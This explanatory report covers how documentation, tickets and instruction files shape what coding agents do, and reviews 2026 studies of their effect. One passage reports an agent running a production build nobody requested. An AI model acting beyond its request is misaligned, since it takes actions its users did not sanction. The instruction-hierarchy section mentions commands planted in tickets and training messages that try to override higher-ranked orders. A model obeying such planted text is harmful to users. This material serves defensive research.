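# Context engineering across the software development lifecycle: how documentation, tickets and tests shape what coding agents do

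## What information does a coding agent have when it starts a task?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Earlier programming assistants completed the line a developer was typing, whereas a coding agent starts from a goal, such as a bug report, finds and changes the relevant files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *Introduction to agentic coding* (2025) describes this as a change from autocomplete to autonomous work on multi-step tasks.

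A program called the harness gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands the model requests and determines what text the model receives at each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

A model's context is all the text it receives as input at a given step. Training gives the model broad knowledge of programming and some knowledge of well-known open-source projects, but its information about a company's private code comes only from the context. Context engineering means deciding what information an agent receives, in what form and when. The term spread in June 2025, when Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, recommended it on X in place of "prompt engineering". The companion term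 "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

### The loop

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online bookshop gives an agent a ticket (a written request for a piece of work) that contains one sentence: "Customers should be able to cancel an order from their order page."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles a ticket. The harness puts the ticket into a prompt, along with other material, and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the repository for the word "order". If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies without a tool request, which ends the turn.

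For the bookshop, the agent might search for "order", open the orders module and the order page, add a cancel button and a function behind it, run the tests, read the error from one that fails, correct the function and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which overlap in practice. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. If the agent reports that the task is done, then, the model has judged from the evidence it collected that the cancel button works.

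The mechanism needs very little code. Barbaste and colleagues point to Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of roughly 100 lines of Python with one loop, one prompt template and one tool, which runs shell commands. Commercial harnesses add permissions, error recovery, helper agents and much else. The eleven harnesses find code by searching for literal text, matching file names and parsing the code's structure. None uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, so the wording of the code matters. If the bookshop's programmers called a cancelled order "voided", a search for "cancel" finds nothing, and the agent has to guess the other word or find the code by reading.

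### Why each session starts from nothing

A language model retains no information between calls. Codex can refer to a file it opened an hour ago only because the harness resends the whole conversation, including old tool output, with every request. Duke University's course page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* warns students about this because the effect looks much like memory.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its recent models. When a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. This step, called compaction, can drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, because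 Claude Code rereads that file from disk after compaction.

A new session starts without the earlier conversation, and only written material carries over. People write instruction files, and Claude Code also keeps notes on corrections and preferences, called auto memory. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of each session. These notes stay on one machine and are not shared between colleagues. Codex has a similar optional feature, and OpenAI's *Memories* tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex reads, or in documents checked in to the repository. So if the bookshop's developer tells an agent on Monday that nobody may cancel a packed order, a colleague's agent will not have that information on Tuesday.

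### What each stage of delivery leaves behind

Teams usually describe software development as a series of stages, from requirements to release, although most repeat them in small rounds. Each stage leaves artefacts, meaning documents, code or records that outlast the conversation that produced them.

| Stage | What the team leaves behind | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Tickets, acceptance criteria, sometimes a specification | The one-sentence request for a cancel button |
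| Design | Plans, architecture decision records | A two-year-old note on why refunds go through a queue |
| Coding | Source code, commit history | An orders module with the states placed, paid, packed and shipped |
| Testing | Test suite, logs of test runs | A test that no order goes back from shipped to packed |
| Review | Pull requests with reviewers' comments | A remark that every change of state belongs in the audit log |
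| Release | Release notes, deployment settings, incident reports | A report on the day the shop refunded some orders twice |

Acceptance criteria are the checkable conditions a ticket must meet to count as done. A specification describes the intended behaviour of a feature before anyone builds it, and a plan lists the steps for building it. An architecture decision record is a short, dated note of a design decision and the reasons for it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues review before merging it.

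The bookshop's ticket leaves open whether a customer can cancel an order that the warehouse has already packed. A new employee would settle this in two minutes by asking a colleague who remembers the meeting where the warehouse manager objected. LeadDev's *Your SDLC is your context engineering* (2026), an engineer's account of rebuilding the software development lifecycle (SDLC) at the startup Vendict, contrasts people with agents on this point. People get by with scattered information because they remember meetings and ask on Slack, whereas "agents act only on the artifacts they can see." The article reports one team's first month, which would be weak evidence for a claim about results, but this claim follows from how the loop works and hardly depends on the team's experience.

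The contrast is not absolute. Claude Code can ask the user questions, and a harness can connect to an issue tracker or a chat service, where the agent could find an old Slack thread. But somebody has to set up the connection, the warehouse manager's objection has to exist in writing, and the agent has to search for it. In an unattended run, nobody answers questions. AI companies also expect models not to ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while taking care over side effects in the real world. It went further in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which calls for good judgment in situations that instructions do not address. Given a one-line ticket, the agent ends up making a plausible guess. It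 may let customers cancel orders at any point before shipping, which fits the states in the code but conflicts with the warehouse manager's objection.

### What the model receives, in order

Claude Code first sends the system prompt, which Anthropic writes and users do not normally see. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) lists the prompt's coding advice, which includes reading before editing and keeping changes minimal.

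Claude Code then adds a user message that the user did not type. It contains instruction files, starting with the developer's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to every project, followed by the project's CLAUDE.md, which the team shares through the repository. If the project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code can load AGENTS.md instead. The harness puts a preamble above these files, reproduced in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which states that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly. The developer's own request comes after the files. Code, documents and test results are added later as tool output, and only if the agent opens or runs something.

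Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample session in which Claude fixes a login bug, with representative sizes. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens and the project's CLAUDE.md takes 1,800. With the personal file, memory notes, tool names and a few smaller items, the context holds about 7,850 tokens before the developer types anything. The request adds 45. Claude then opens four files, which add 6,900 tokens, and runs the tests, which add 1,200. By the end, the session holds about 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the example's 200,000-token window. The request is therefore a very small part of what the model reads, however carefully the developer phrases it.

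Codex CLI assembles its prompt in a similar order, which Bolin gives item by item:

1. a system message, which OpenAI's server controls;
2. the definitions of the tools;
3. general instructions for the model in use;
4. a developer message on the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run, and on when to ask for permission;
5. optionally, a developer message from the user's own settings;
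6. a user message with the contents of the instruction files;
7. a user message with the working folder and the type of shell;
8. the request.

Codex first reads the developer's global AGENTS.md, then checks each folder from the root of the repository down to the current one, reading at most one file from each folder. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that later files override earlier ones because they are closer to the task. Codex rereads the files each time it starts, so an edit to AGENTS.md takes effect in the next run.

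### The instruction hierarchy

The role, a label on each message, matters more than the message's position in the prompt. Bolin describes the role as a sign of how much weight the content should have. AI companies train their models to respect a ranking of these roles, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024). OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranked message only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. The ranking protects users against strangers who plant commands in a ticket or web page that an agent will read.

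OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how to train models to follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. Each exercise pairs a high-ranked message, such as an order to answer only "Yes" or "No", with a lower-ranked message that tries to make the model break that order. A short script checks the reply, and the model earns a reward for obeying the higher-ranked message. After such training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95, up from 0.84, on OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between system and user messages. OpenAI has kept the principle since, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision of the Model Spec contains an updated "chain of command", the rules for which instructions apply when they conflict.

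The weight an agent gives a sentence depends on how the sentence reaches the model. Suppose the bookshop's developers write in CLAUDE.md that every change of state belongs in the audit log. The model receives this as a user message. If a reviewer made the same point in an old pull request, the model receives it as tool output, and only if the agent looks up that pull request. A ticket can arrive either way. If a developer pastes its text into the request, it is part of a user message, but if the developer types "do ticket 212", the agent has to fetch the text with a tool. The second method usually works too, because the request itself points to the ticket, and Xu and Wu note that agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter. The existing code always arrives as tool output, and Xu and Wu say this is why agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file over the code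 it describes.

A coding agent may not follow even high-priority instructions. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, and that any step that must happen every time should go in a hook, which is a command the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model decides.

### How researchers measure the effect of a document

Most experiments on coding agents reuse work that people have already finished. Suppose the bookshop's programmers added the cancel button themselves last year. A researcher restores the repository to its state just before that change and gives an agent the original ticket. Afterwards, the researcher runs the tests that the programmers wrote for their own version on the agent's code. These are called hidden tests because the agent never sees them. The agent has resolved the task if the hidden tests pass and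 the older tests still pass, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues, made this method standard. To measure what a document contributes, researchers run the same tasks with and without it and keep everything else the same.

Hidden tests can check requirements that the ticket does not state, which matters a great deal for research on tickets and documentation. If the bookshop's programmers knew about the warehouse, their tests probably check that a customer cannot cancel a packed order. An agent that allows it fails even though it did everything the ticket asked, so the resolve rate partly measures how complete the ticket is. Tests can also require a function name that no ticket mentions. If the project is public, the model may have seen the original solution in its training data. Passing the tests also does not show that a reviewer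 would accept the code.

Some researchers build their own projects instead. Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules. They had two agents each add a feature to every project four times, twice with one extra sentence of instruction and twice without it, for 320 runs in all. A script classified the choices in the new code, and held-out tests checked that the feature worked. Writing the projects themselves lets researchers control what the documents and code contain, and the projects cannot have been in any model's training data. But these projects are far smaller and tidier than a company's repository, so results from them need to be confirmed on real code.

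Repeated runs matter because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Results also depend on the model and the date. Mini-SWE-Agent has 100 lines of code, and its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. But Barbaste and colleagues caution that these scores come from different models and dates. A difference in resolve rate is evidence of a document's effect only when the model and the harness stayed the same.

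Researchers also record the tokens, money, minutes or tool calls each run uses, since a document can increase these without changing the resolve rate. They keep the trajectory too, which is the full sequence of an agent's messages and tool calls on a task. They need it to tell whether an agent never opened the bookshop's note about the refund queue, or opened it and built something else anyway. The remedy would be to make the note easier to find if the agent never opened it, and perhaps to rewrite it if the agent did.

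## Which project documents do agents read, and how much is too much?

Recordings of ordinary work show which documents agents open outside experiments. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, sampled 557 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings that developers volunteered. The sessions contain 94,813 events, such as opening a file, editing code or running a test. Only 3,033 of these, about 3%, involved documentation, and 241 sessions had no documentation events.

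Files written for or by agents account for 60.5% of the documentation events. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md make up 35.4%. Another 25.1% are working notes, meaning the plans, brainstorms and logs that agents write for their own later use. The nine types of document researchers have traditionally studied, including architecture descriptions, installation guides and changelogs, together account for 10.6%. API references, which explain how to call a library or service, account for 1.3%, and troubleshooting guides for 0.4%.

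Agents write documents almost as often as they read them. Gao and Chen counted 1,615 reads and searches against 1,401 edits and new files. Nearly half of the events involving instruction files were edits, so agents regularly change the text that will guide later agents.

Gao and Chen calculated these shares only from tool calls on files in the repository. A harness loads instruction files at the start of a session without a tool call, so the 35.4% leaves out the main way these files reach a model. The recordings also omit web pages that agents read through a browser, descriptions inside source code and whatever the model learned in training. A model that already knows a popular library has little reason to open its reference, so the 1.3% is poor evidence that agents work without that information.

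A language model sorted the ambiguous files, and no person checked its "working notes" label. More than four in five sessions in the collection come from Claude Code. Gao and Chen oversampled the other agents, and correcting for this lowers the 60.5% to 55.1%. The corrected share is about half if only reads and searches count.

### When agents open a document, and what they do next

Most documentation events (70.2%) followed neither a user's instruction nor a recent failure. Users prompted 20.4%, and failures prompted 7.5%. After a failed test, build or tool call, agents usually read code or tried again. They turned to documentation first in 5.4% of 2,034 cases. An agent working on a failing refund test would probably not open the bookshop's report on the day it refunded orders twice unless a person or an instruction file pointed to it.

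Agents edited code immediately after only 3 of 1,328 document reads. They edited code within three events after 23.2% of reads, compared with 22.1% of other points in the same sessions. A statistical adjustment for the stage of work shows a modest increase in editing after reads, so Gao and Chen leave open whether reading leads to coding.

The result for testing is clearer. Agents ran a test within three events of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere, and the difference remains after the adjustment. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent visibly checked its code against a document. Agents may do this in their reasoning, which tool calls do not reveal, or they may run the test suite instead because it takes less effort.

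Gao and Chen also examined 33,097 pull requests that agents opened on public GitHub repositories, and 41.5% of these changed documentation. Among the 4,386 that had several commits and changed both code and documentation, code came first in 2,076 and documentation in 440, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. In the other 1,870, both first changed in the same commit, so the order is unknown. Commits show when an agent saved its work, not when it planned it. Still, these agents seem to write documentation by default as a record of finished code, so a team that wants a specification first has to ask for one.

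### What instruction files contain

For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their top-level folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Where both files existed, one usually just pointed to the other, so Zarzycki counted them as one set of instructions. The median set had 818 words, and a tenth had more than 3,000.

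About half of the statements in a typical set are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and files. The most common rules concern code conventions (74.4% of repositories), building the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). Rules in half of the repositories require agents to verify their work before declaring it done. The instructions come without a reason in 74.0% of cases, which leaves an agent little basis for judging whether a rule applies to an unusual case.

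Claude models split the files into 341,852 statements and sorted them. When Zarzycki classified a sample of 60 by hand, the models agreed with him about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. They agreed on its subject area less than half the time, so the subject percentages are rough.

An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected 2,303 instruction files from repositories in which agents were already contributing code. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture in 68.1%, but security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. For the bookshop's cancel button, the file might omit the rule that the server must check that an order belongs to the customer cancelling it. A capable model may add that check without being told to.

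The files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers maintain them through frequent small additions and seldom delete anything.

### Common faults

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, gathered advice from 14 articles and condensed it into six faults. They then looked for these in the instruction files of 100 popular projects, collected in January 2026. A language model searched for four of the faults, and a researcher checked every hit. Line counts and commit counts identified the other two.

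| Fault | Meaning | Files affected, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that an automatic checker already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks take up space in every session | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its first commit | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two lines contradict each other | 16 |
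| Blind reference | The file names a document without explaining what it covers or when to read it | 14 |

The SuperClaude Framework, a set of extensions for Claude Code, has a blind reference. Its file mentions a plugin system planned for version 5.0 and refers the agent to `docs/plugin-reorg.md` "for details". An agent has to either load the whole document to find out whether it is relevant, or skip it and risk missing something it needs. A better line for the bookshop would be: "Before changing how orders are cancelled, read `docs/refund-queue.md`, which explains why refunds go through a queue."

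The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, has contradictory instructions. One section puts components in `packages/ui/components`, but another has the agent create each new component in `packages/components`. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may choose between contradictory rules arbitrarily. Thirteen of the 16 files with contradictions were also over the 200-line limit, as one would expect if people add lines without rereading the old ones.

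The catalogue lists things that experienced users advise against. Dos Santos and colleagues took the 200-line limit from Anthropic's documentation and did not measure whether agents do worse with longer files.

### Loading at the start or on demand

Several of these faults come from putting text where every session loads it. For example, the instruction file of quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, has a five-step procedure for supporting a new operating system, which is useless to an agent doing other work. Harnesses now offer several ways to load such text only when an agent needs it.

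One way is to put an instruction file in a subfolder. Codex loads such files when it starts. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Hermes also add a subfolder's file later, when the agent reads something in that part of the project. If the bookshop keeps the warehouse rule in `orders/AGENTS.md`, an agent working on the orders module receives it, but one repairing the search page does not. The harness adds the file automatically, so this does not depend on the model finding the rule. In Gemini CLI and Hermes, though, the file arrives as part of a tool's output, which ranks below a user message in the instruction hierarchy, so a rule there may have less influence than one in the main file.

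The other way lets the model choose what to load. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. The harness first loads only the skill's name and a short description, and the model requests the full text if the description fits the work. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support this format. Teams can also write topic pages and mention them in the main file. Both methods fail if the description is poor, which is why the blind reference matters. Gao and Chen never saw an agent follow a link from one document to another, so a short index that describes every page is probably safer than pages that refer to each other.

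A file that is always loaded and wiki pages that agents open when needed are hard to compare fairly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested one against the other, but in two of the three repositories the wiki had at least ten times as many words as the file.

Loading tool descriptions only when they are needed can save a lot of context. Many teams connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each service adds descriptions of its tools. In the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), loading all of these descriptions used 40% of the context budget before the user had typed anything. Loading a short list first, and full descriptions only for a service the agent selected, cut this to under 5%.

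### Does a long context make agents worse?

The median set of instruction files is 818 words, or a little over 1,000 tokens, which is roughly a tenth of a percent of a one-million-token window. Long files are a concern because models may use each piece of information less reliably as the total amount of text grows.

That concern comes from tests of models on their own. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input. In 2025 Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and used the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as the input grows. According to *Tokalator* (2026), the decline was uneven, occurred even on simple tasks, and was worse when the input contained distracting material. A coding task requires more than finding one fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can retrieve a single fact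 from its full 128,000-token input, but becomes unreliable at much shorter lengths when a change depends on how several files relate.

Length itself looks less harmful in the 2026 experiments with coding agents. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents received the same five facts in either 38 or 664 words. The longer version did no harm, even with smaller models. In a harder variant, agents given the long description failed completely, which the researchers traced to missing information rather than length. A few hundred words is a mild test, but the results suggest that leaving out a needed fact to save space does more harm than the extra words would.

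Larger context windows also helped in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), where the model Qwen3.6 scored higher on the same 169 tasks as its window grew from about 20,000 to 262,000 tokens. However, the researchers ran the three window sizes at different times.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain much of this in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They ran four open models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3, in their own harness with context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one condition the harness kept the full history, and a run failed if the history outgrew the window. In four others the harness shortened the history during the run.

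On SWE-bench Verified, shortening the context raised the resolve rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. The share of unshortened runs that outgrew the window fell from 78.7% to 8.7% between those sizes. Shortening therefore helped mostly by letting runs finish. If old material had been confusing the models, removing it should have helped more at 128,000 tokens. The models tested are weaker than the current leaders, and the largest window was well below a million tokens.

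### Long sessions and their accumulated mistakes

Long sessions also have more steps at which an agent can make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and errors are independent, it gets all H steps right with probability r^H. At 98% per step, a 10-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task 13%.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effects of step count and context length, using artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Success fell as steps accumulated, and fell faster when the agent saw only a shortened history. The nine models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now very old, and none of the tasks involved code, so the results are only a hint about coding agents.

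The strongest evidence on real code comes from Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the chains in three setups:

- The repository contained the correct human fixes for all earlier bugs. Agents resolved 58.9% of bugs.
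- The repository contained the agent's own earlier fixes, and each bug began a new conversation. Agents resolved 36.5%.
- The repository contained the agent's own earlier fixes, and the conversation continued from bug to bug. Agents resolved 36.9%.

Starting a new conversation made almost no difference on average, although GPT-5.5 did somewhat better when it kept the old one. Most of the loss came from the state of the code. Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on later bugs and found that in 318 of them the same agent could fix the bug when the earlier fixes were correct. Where they could trace the cause to a single file, the agent's earlier fix was usually incomplete. In the MONAI project, one bug needed changes to five files, but an agent edited only the two named in the issue.

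Instructions can improve an agent's initial code without preventing this decay. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs as the requirements grew. Better prompts reduced the initial deterioration in the code's structure by up to 62.3%, but the code kept getting worse with each round.

### What summaries and sub-agents do about it

Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary once the history reaches a threshold. Gemini CLI compacts at half the model's limit, while Claude Code waits until about 13,000 tokens remain and then puts up to five files back into the context.

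*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the context window is nearly full to summarise leaves the model working with outdated and mistaken material for many steps, while summarising at fixed intervals can interrupt a half-finished piece of work. Agents create some of the outdated material themselves when they edit a file, because the copy they read earlier stays in the context and is now wrong (*StateTape*, 2026).

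A more basic weakness of summaries is that the model must choose what to keep before it knows what the rest of the session will require (*Wait...what was I doing?*, 2026). According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and several other agents also build each new summary on the previous one, so a lost detail does not come back.

Keeping the full history in storage and letting the agent search it did not consistently help with this problem when Fan and colleagues tested it. Their harness replaced old tool output with short stubs and gave the model a tool for retrieving the originals, but the models hardly ever used it. Across 32 comparisons with the same harness without retrieval, the version with it did better in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in three. The cheapest method was to remove old tool output first and summarise only if the history was still too long, and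 it resolved about as many tasks as the alternatives.

Another approach is to give part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate model conversation with its own context that returns only its result. This keeps bulky file contents out of the main conversation. Jin and colleagues compared using sub-agents to view and edit files with summarising the history and with keeping it in full. On the third bug in a chain, with their own earlier fixes in place, agents resolved 27.7% with the full history, 20.6% with summaries and 17.5% with sub-agents.

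The comparison puts both remedies at some disadvantage. Summarising began at 50,000 tokens, although every model had a context window of at least 200,000, and the sub-agents often ran on a smaller model. The comparison also leaves out sub-agents that only search a codebase and report where something is. Still, it suggests keeping the history intact while there is room and letting the main agent make its own edits.

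Agents can also write important information to a file, where its exact wording is kept even when the context is summarized. Gao and Chen suggest that their sessions may contain many working notes because models with limited context use files as memory. The bookshop's developer could ask the agent to save its plan for the cancel button, including the rule about packed orders. Since Fan's models rarely looked back, the developer should also tell the agent in CLAUDE.md to reread the plan before changing the orders module.

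## Do instruction files help agents solve more tasks?

In most experiments, adding an instruction file to an ordinary project has raised or lowered the share of tasks an agent solves by only a few percentage points. Large gains have appeared mainly where the file gave the model facts it lacked or where the model was weak. Instruction files have a much clearer effect on how agents work. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend them, and their harnesses can generate a first version by scanning the repository.

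### Generated files, developers' files and no file

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich made the most direct comparison, first posted in February and since revised. Half of the experiment uses SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 bug reports from well-known Python projects. None of those projects maintains an instruction file, so the researchers had models generate the files. The other half uses CTXBENCH, which they built from 138 tasks in 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had already written instruction files.

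Four pairs of agent and model attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. On CTXBENCH each pair worked without a file, with a generated file and with the developers' own file. The resolve rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
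| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points here and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Neither difference from having no file is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance would produce a gap of 2.4 points or more about 21% of the time. The developers' files did beat the generated ones by a statistically significant margin. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so any single row is weak evidence, including the 8-point drop for Sonnet 4.5.

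The paper also gives the gap between the two kinds of file as 7%. This is a relative difference, and the averages, 62.0 and 57.8, are only 4.2 points apart. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help*, written about the first version, reported a gain of about 4 percentage points from human-written files. That number still circulates, but it may confuse percent with percentage points, since the gain in the current figures is 4% in relative terms and 2.4 points.

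Instruction files raised costs more clearly than they raised success rates. Generated files increased the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Files written by developers added about three steps per task and raised costs by up to 19%.

### What agents do with the file

The files did not raise success rates, even though the agents followed them. Agents used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times when it did not. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests and opened more files. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text when given a generated instruction file, which suggests that extra instructions make a task harder.

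When the researchers cut the section on testing from the generated instruction files, GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and its resolve rate hardly changed. Cutting the overview or the section on tools did not significantly change the resolve rate either.

An overview describes the codebase, often by listing folders and what they contain. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the files generated by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. To test whether overviews work, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the human fix had changed. Instruction files did not reduce the number of steps. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer with them because it searched for the instruction files and read them, sometimes several times, even though the harness had already put them in its context.

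It makes sense that overviews add little. At the bookshop, telling an agent that the `orders` folder contains the code for orders saves it one search. Telling it that programmers call a cancelled order "voided" would save it far more, but a model that generates an overview from folder names would probably leave that out.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH projects, including the README files, and reran three of the four agents. Generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a generated file mostly repeats what the agent could read elsewhere in a normal repository, but it may be worth having in a project with no documentation.

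### Evidence that agents work faster

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that the files reduced running time and output, whereas the ETH Zurich team found extra costs. For each of 124 merged pull requests from 10 projects, they restored the project to its state before the change and had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, redo the change with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 seconds without it, a reduction of 28.6%. The median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.6%.

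These savings are limited. Output was only about 1% of the tokens in a median run, because most tokens are input that the harness resends at every step. The median total rose by 1.3%, while the mean total fell by 10%, which indicates that the file mainly shortened a few very long runs.

Lulla and colleagues also chose conditions that favour a useful file. They kept only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions, and only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files. They inspected 50 outputs to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

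Speed is also a noisy measure. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot CLI two small tasks in a real project, with and without a twelve-line instruction file. In a single run per condition, the harder task took 44% longer with the file, but the median of five runs was about 10% faster with it. That advantage came from two runs without the file in which the agent got lost in the repository or ran an unrequested production build. The test covers one project, and its publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation, maintains the AGENTS.md format.

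### Two agents, three repositories

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri measured correctness and effort. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from merged pull requests in three Python projects. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times without a context file, three times with the project's AGENTS.md always in context and three times with wiki pages it could open when needed, for a total of 288 graded runs.

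Claude Code solved the task in 24 of 45 runs without a file and in 25 of 45 with AGENTS.md. Codex solved it in 30 of 51 runs without a file and in 29 of 51 with AGENTS.md. The wiki did not help either.

Khatri then examined the runs that came closest to passing and found none that would have passed if the agent had known another fact about the project. One task, in Google's Firebase library, required the code to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request had failed. Another task, in the opshin compiler, required the code to reject a certain kind of argument. The agent knew the rule but connected the check wrongly. Re-running these two tasks with the real instruction files did not turn a failure into a pass for either agent.

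The file did change how Claude Code tested its work on opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. Codex showed no such saving, and only a handful of tasks are involved, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it fits the ETH Zurich result that a specific instruction about a command changes what the agent does.

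### Do the words in the file matter?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that almost any instruction file helps. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 50.0% without a file, and 63.8% with either a curated set of good practices or three files drawn at random from public collections. It solved 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as advice on the web library React for a Python bug, and 56.9% with a popular set of rules whose sentences had been shuffled.

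The researchers suggest that any structured set of instructions makes the model more careful, an effect they call priming. None of the seven comparisons with the baseline is significant on its own, so the researchers rely on all seven favoring the instruction files. If the files had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, all seven would favor the files less than 1% of the time.

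But the comparisons are not independent, because all seven use the same baseline run. If the agent happened to do badly in that run, every condition would look good, and other results suggest this happened. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent without rules solved 60.3%, averaged over three runs. The curated and random files beat that figure by only 3.5 points, and several of the others fall below it. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent scored 65.7% with the full set of 18 curated rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without rules.

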